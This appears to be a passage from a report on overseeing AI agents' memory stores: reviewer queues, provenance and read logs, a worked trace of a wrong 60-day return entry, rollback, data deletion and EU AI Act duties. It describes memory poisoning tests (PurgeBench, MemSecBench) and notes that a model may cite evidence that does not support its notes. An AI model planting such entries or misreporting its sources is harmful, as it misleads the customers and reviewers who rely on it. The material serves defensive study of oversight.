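Using a note before it has been reviewed reduces the loss from waiting but also lets some harm through. Suppose it halves the loss from delay, and a bad note misleads one task out of 20 before anyone sees it. With an eight-hour wait, the loss of 2.5 minutes per review becomes a gain of about one minute. The benefit depends on when the note is useful. A note about this afternoon's tests may be most useful right away, while a user's dietary preference is mostly useful in later conversations.

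If an agent can use a note before a reviewer approves it, rejecting the note later doesn't undo what the agent did with it. The agent may have changed code because of the note, or drafted a second note that depends on it, and the second note can reach a different reviewer who doesn't know about the first. Software should therefore record which pending notes a session used and list them beside anything else the session proposes. Long-running agents also need a limit on this use, because a three-week session could otherwise rely on an unapproved note throughout. Memorywire doesn't offer this kind of provisional use.

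### Limits on waiting and on the queue

While reviewers keep up, a time limit on unread proposals rejects few of them. For example, a one-hour limit would reject almost none in the simple queue with 115 arrivals an hour, where fewer than one proposal in a hundred takes longer than an hour.

With 1,500 proposals in a working day and one reviewer, at least 540 will expire, however long the time limit is. If 5% of proposals are bad, about 513 of those would be good changes. The queue would look healthy because the proposals that don't expire get prompt answers, but what the agents learn would depend on how long each proposal had waited. A company that uses a time limit should count the expired proposals and treat a rising number as a sign that it has too few reviewers. It can also have reviewers take the most valuable or urgent proposals first, so that the ones that expire matter less, though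 minor but correct notes may then never be read.

*Flow-by-Flow* instead limits what enters the queue. Software measures and routes submissions without judging their content, and reviewers receive only as much work as they have time for. If the admitted work never exceeds the reviewers' capacity by more than five hours over any stretch of days, the backlog can never grow by more than five hours. That makes the delay predictable, but the company still has to decide whether the changes it doesn't admit wait outside the queue, take effect unread, or are discarded.

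*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each item, and how often reviewers overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers. Pausing agents loses the work they would have done, which may be worth far more than their notes. For memory, it seems better to let them keep working but propose fewer changes. Software can merge identical proposals from different sessions before anyone reads them, and agents can propose only lessons likely to matter again. Cutting proposals from 1.5 a session to 0.5 would reduce the reading from 12.5 hours a day to just over four. However, the agents would then choose which lessons people see, and a reviewer can't correct an agent that wrongly leaves one out.

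## What the record lets people trace and undo

Approving changes beforehand is harder to justify if people can find and repair mistakes later. How much they can repair depends on what the software saved before anyone noticed the problem. When a memory turns out to be wrong, a team usually has five questions.

| Question | Fields needed |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The entry's identifier, its old and new text, a version number and the time |
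| Who or what proposed it? | The person, program or agent session, and whoever started that session |
| On what evidence? | Links to the exact messages, files or tool results, and to any older entries it draws on |
| Who approved it? | The reviewer's own account, the decision, the time, and what the screen showed |
| Which later actions used it? | For each session, the entries and versions the agent loaded, and what it then did |

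Software can fill in most of these fields without extra work from people. The evidence field is the least reliable because a model may cite passages that don't support what it wrote, as Liu and Zhao found with their DERIVAUDIT method. The links are still worth keeping because a person can check the cited passage against what the model wrote.

Ding and colleagues turn their six questions about stored items into a record that software could attach to every memory. Most memory systems explicitly represent only a memory's text. The proposed record lists the decisions the memory has influenced, to help people reverse its effects. Those decisions come after the memory is saved, so software has to add to the list each time an agent acts on the memory.

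### Approval and use

A record of approval shows who accepted which wording and when, and it is complete once the reviewer has decided. A record of use starts then and grows for as long as agents load the memory. A company that keeps only approval records can look up who approved "Start Redis before running the API tests", but not whether any agent has ever read it.

Loading a memory is also different from acting on it, since an agent may receive 40 entries and need only one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Investigators need to trace influence to find the damage, and to check support to decide whether the memory was wrong.

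Approval records can contain less information than they appear to. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls miss many failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as unclear roles or poor oversight. A log entry for a memory change that reads "approved, 10:14" doesn't show whether the reviewer could see the evidence. A saved copy of the approval screen would at least show that.

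### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose that on March 3 a shop's customer service agent tells a customer she can return a coat she bought 45 days earlier. The shop's limit is 30 days, so the warehouse refuses the coat and she complains.

Staff open the log of her session. Software had loaded 12 memory entries, two of them about returns. One explains how to print a label, and the other, entry 217, reads "Customers have 60 days to return goods". To test whether this entry caused the mistake, staff ask the agent the same question ten times with the entry and ten times without it. The agent answers 60 days every time with the entry, but looks up the shop's policy and answers 30 days without it.

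The version history shows that an agent wrote the entry on December 10 and that nobody has changed it since. The evidence link leads to a message from a manager: "Over the holidays, customers have 60 days to return goods." The offer ended on January 31, but the agent had left the holiday condition out of the entry. According to the approval record, a team leader accepted the entry on December 11, from a screen that showed it without the manager's message. The team leader could not spot the omission, so the shop should change the screen as well as the entry.

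Correcting the entry takes a minute, but other customers may have received the same answer. The record of use lists 400 sessions that loaded entry 217. Of these, 150 took place before February 1, while the 60-day limit was still correct. The other 250 include 35 that dealt with returns, and staff find wrong promises in 14 of those.

Staff also have to look for memories that grew out of this one. A search for entries that cite entry 217 turns up a skill for answering emails about returns, which an agent wrote in January and which repeats the 60-day limit. A separate email agent, which never loads entry 217 itself, has used the skill in 60 sessions since February 1 and made 11 more wrong promises. In general, if $D(m)$ is the set of entries derived from memory $m$, directly or through other entries, and $S(e)$ is the set of sessions that loaded entry $e$ while it was wrong, the sessions to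 check are

$$\bigcup_{e\,\in\,\{m\}\cup D(m)} S(e)$$

Here that means 310 sessions, which contain 25 promises for the shop to put right.

### When nobody logged the reads

Without a record of use, staff could still search the store for text about returns, find entry 217 and follow it back to the manager's message. They would know that the entry went live on December 11, but not which sessions had loaded it. If the shop's agents had run 6,000 sessions since February 1, any of those might have loaded the entry or the skill.

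Searching the transcripts for "60 days" would find some of the promises but miss an agent that wrote "you have until April" or one that approved a late return through a tool without mentioning the limit. If the shop had deleted its transcripts too, staff could do little more than wait for complaints. Staff would also be less sure of the cause if someone had since edited entry 217, because the entry would no longer match what the agent saw on March 3.

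A log of reads matters less where software loads the whole store into every session, as Hermes Agent does with its two small files. Every session that starts after the change receives the entry, so the version history and session dates are enough to identify the affected sessions. The log is most useful for large stores where each session receives only search results. ChatGPT users may not even be able to identify what caused an answer, since ChatGPT's list of sources can omit things that shaped it.

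Memorywire's search log lets people trace a memory forward only if each row includes the identifiers of the entries the search returned. Someone who wants to hide a mistake might also alter the log. Memorywire's own code only adds rows, but anyone who can write to the database file can change or delete them. Munirathinam plans to store in each row a fingerprint of the row before it, so that an altered row would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. A person who controls the whole file could recalculate the later fingerprints, so the plan also includes regular copies to storage that blocks changes. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report any protection against tampering.

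### Why audit and rollback fail together

Researchers have studied how to save and find memories much more than how to account for them. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of a memory's life each covered, and a work could count toward several stages.

| Stage | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 |
| Writing them | 200 |
| Auditing how agents used them | 88 |
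| Forgetting them | 66 |
| Rolling back their effects | 27 |

A work counts toward a stage if it touches that stage, whether or not it tests it well. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a full census. Still, the ten-to-one gap between retrieval and rollback is too large to be an accident of selection.

Audit and rollback fail together because they need the same information. To audit an action, people follow links from it to the memories behind it, and from those memories to their sources. To reverse a memory's effects, they follow the links in the other direction. Software has to save these links when it writes the memory and when the agent acts, because no tool can reliably reconstruct them later. In the shop, a missing link between entry 217 and the email skill would have hidden 11 promises from the audit and left the skill in use after the repair.

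Background consolidation often breaks the links between a memory and its sources. When a model condenses ten notes from ten sessions into one summary, the summary needs to list all ten sources, but it typically doesn't. Benchmarks give developers little reason to fix this. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the whole chain from source to outcome.

### Cleaning up a store by source

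Provenance can also help people clean up a store after someone has deliberately put false or harmful entries into it. Munirathinam tested this with PurgeBench, a benchmark that places 30 harmful entries of five classes in a memory store, runs a clean-up procedure and scores the result. Let $E$ be the score for removing harmful entries, $U$ the score for keeping useful ones, and $R$ the score for preventing the harmful ones from coming back. The total is

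$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

A procedure that does nothing scores zero because $E$ is zero, and one that wipes the store scores zero because $U$ is zero. With $E=0.8$, $U=1$ and $R=0.72$, the score is 0.64.

The best of the seven procedures, which removed every entry from an untrusted source, had the same score. It eliminated four of the five classes. A procedure based on content detectors scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The detectors look for typical attack wording and leaked secrets, but these entries looked like ordinary facts.

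In the fifth class, a harmful instruction shares an entry with a true fact from a trusted source. Every automatic procedure failed on this class because deleting the instruction also deletes the fact. Memorywire's recovery tool sets aside suspicious entries from trusted sources for a person to review. Munirathinam suggests that future tools could remove only the harmful words. A reviewer who can edit entries can already do that, which is a good reason to send such entries to one.

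Munirathinam wrote both the benchmark and the tool, and 30 entries is a small test. *MemSecBench* (2026) offers a partial check. It tested repairs to stores that already contained harmful entries, across 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. Repairs removed the harm in 86.3% of cases, kept the good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Removing too much was therefore a more common failure than removing too little, which supports PurgeBench's choice to score both.

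Neither result gives much evidence about honest mistakes. Entry 217 came from a manager, whom any sensible policy would count as a trusted source, so removing entries from untrusted sources would have left it in place. Provenance helps in that case because a person can use it to find the original message.

### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring the shop's whole memory store to the version from December 9 would remove entry 217, but also three months of correct notes. A full restore makes sense mainly when staff can't tell which entries are bad and few good ones have been added since the version being restored.

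A restore may also miss copies of a memory. Ding and colleagues point out that a memory's content can survive in summaries, cached prompts, skills, other agents' stores and embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to search text by meaning. The shop's email skill was one such copy. If it was stored outside the memory store, restoring the store wouldn't change it, and an agent might later read the skill and save the 60-day limit again.

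Actions outside the store are even harder to undo. Ding and colleagues note that researchers use "rollback" for three different operations, so some of the 27 works they count handle only the easiest one.

| What people want to reverse | Example in the shop | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stored memory | The wording of entry 217 | Yes, if the old text or its source survives |
| A task the agent has partly completed | A late return that is approved but not yet shipped | Often, by cancelling the remaining steps |
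| A finished action in the outside world | A refund the customer has spent, or an email she has read | Usually not |

Compensation is the realistic remedy for finished actions. The shop could honour all 25 promises, or apologise and offer vouchers. Either way, it needs the list of affected customers, which only the record of use provides.

Rollback can cause new harm. When software restores an agent to an earlier point in a task, the agent may repeat a request in slightly different words. A payment system would treat this as a new request and could pay the same refund twice. To prevent that, the software has to log each outside action and its result, and give the restored agent the logged result so it doesn't send the request again.

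These limits weaken the case for retrospective review where agents can spend money or contact customers, because $L$ in the formula for prior approval covers whatever people can't recover later. The limits matter much less for notes that only affect drafts a person will check.

### Keeping history and deleting personal data

A complete history helps investigators, but it also keeps text that a person may have the right to have erased. Suppose one of the shop's memories records that a customer returned a jumper because wool gives her a rash, and she asks the shop to delete her data. Deleting the entry does not remove the earlier versions, the session transcript, the diff that the reviewer saw or any summary that mentions the rash.

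Some methods of forgetting leave the memory in storage. One common method lowers a memory's rank over time, so agents retrieve it less often, but the right search can still find it. By default, Memorywire hides a deleted entry and keeps it for the audit trail, but it also offers permanent deletion for requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

An append-only history, in which software can add records but never change them, makes the conflict sharper. It offers the best protection against tampering but is the least suited to deletion requests, and Ding and colleagues found no work that reconciles the two. *MutMem* (2026) describes a design near one extreme, in which single rows cannot be deleted. The only option is to purge the entire store, which an authorised person has to confirm by typing an exact phrase. A shop using that design would have to erase everything it had stored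 about all its customers to remove a record of one customer's rash.

A better compromise is to store the text of each entry separately from the log. The log holds identifiers, times, versions and the sessions that used each entry, while the text is stored where staff can erase it. Redaction in Claude Managed Agents works similarly. After staff erase an entry's text, investigators can still list the sessions that used it but can't read what it said, so they have to judge the damage from the agents' answers.

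The identifiers in such a log shouldn't be fingerprints of the text. Someone who suspected a wool allergy could compute the fingerprint of a sentence stating it and check for a match. MutMem avoids this problem by putting only counts and categories in its purge receipts. Staff should also trace the copies before they erase the original, because its text and links lead them to the summaries.

### What the EU AI Act requires

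The EU's AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Some apply to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The logging rule in *Article 12*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. It doesn't mention changes to memory or reads from it. But if a memory can affect decisions about people, a provider could hardly trace a risky decision without logging both.

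The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. None of this requires a person to approve each change to memory, so the AI Act doesn't settle the dispute between the four views.

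The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer who relied on the 30-day version history in Claude Managed Agents would probably need to export it to keep it long enough.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and August 2027 for others, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates.

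| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, or their safety components | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

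### Why most memory features may fall outside

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so having a memory doesn't make it high-risk. A coding agent's notes about Redis or an assistant's record of someone's favourite restaurants will usually have nothing to do with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Even for those uses, a provider can claim an exception if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. *Article 6* rules out this exception for systems that profile people. That rule applies only to systems whose use is already on the list, so it doesn't make every chatbot with a user profile high-risk.

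It is less certain whether the logging rules cover general-purpose assistants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing suggested otherwise. The guidelines won't be binding even once the Commission adopts them, but on this reading some popular assistants, including their memory, could come under the logging rules.

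Companies probably can't avoid the duties by treating memory as a separate component either. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as exempting only components that are truly separable, do purely procedural or preparatory work, and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. If an agent keeps notes on which applicants a company preferred in the past, those notes would contribute directly to how the agent ranks new applicants.

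Ordinary additions to memory seem unlikely to count as a "substantial modification". *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the definition, which covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. A change to canonical instructions could more easily qualify. The Commission's draft also says that anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. A company that edits a few lines of a general assistant's standing instructions so that it screens job applicants could therefore become responsible for designing the logging and oversight.
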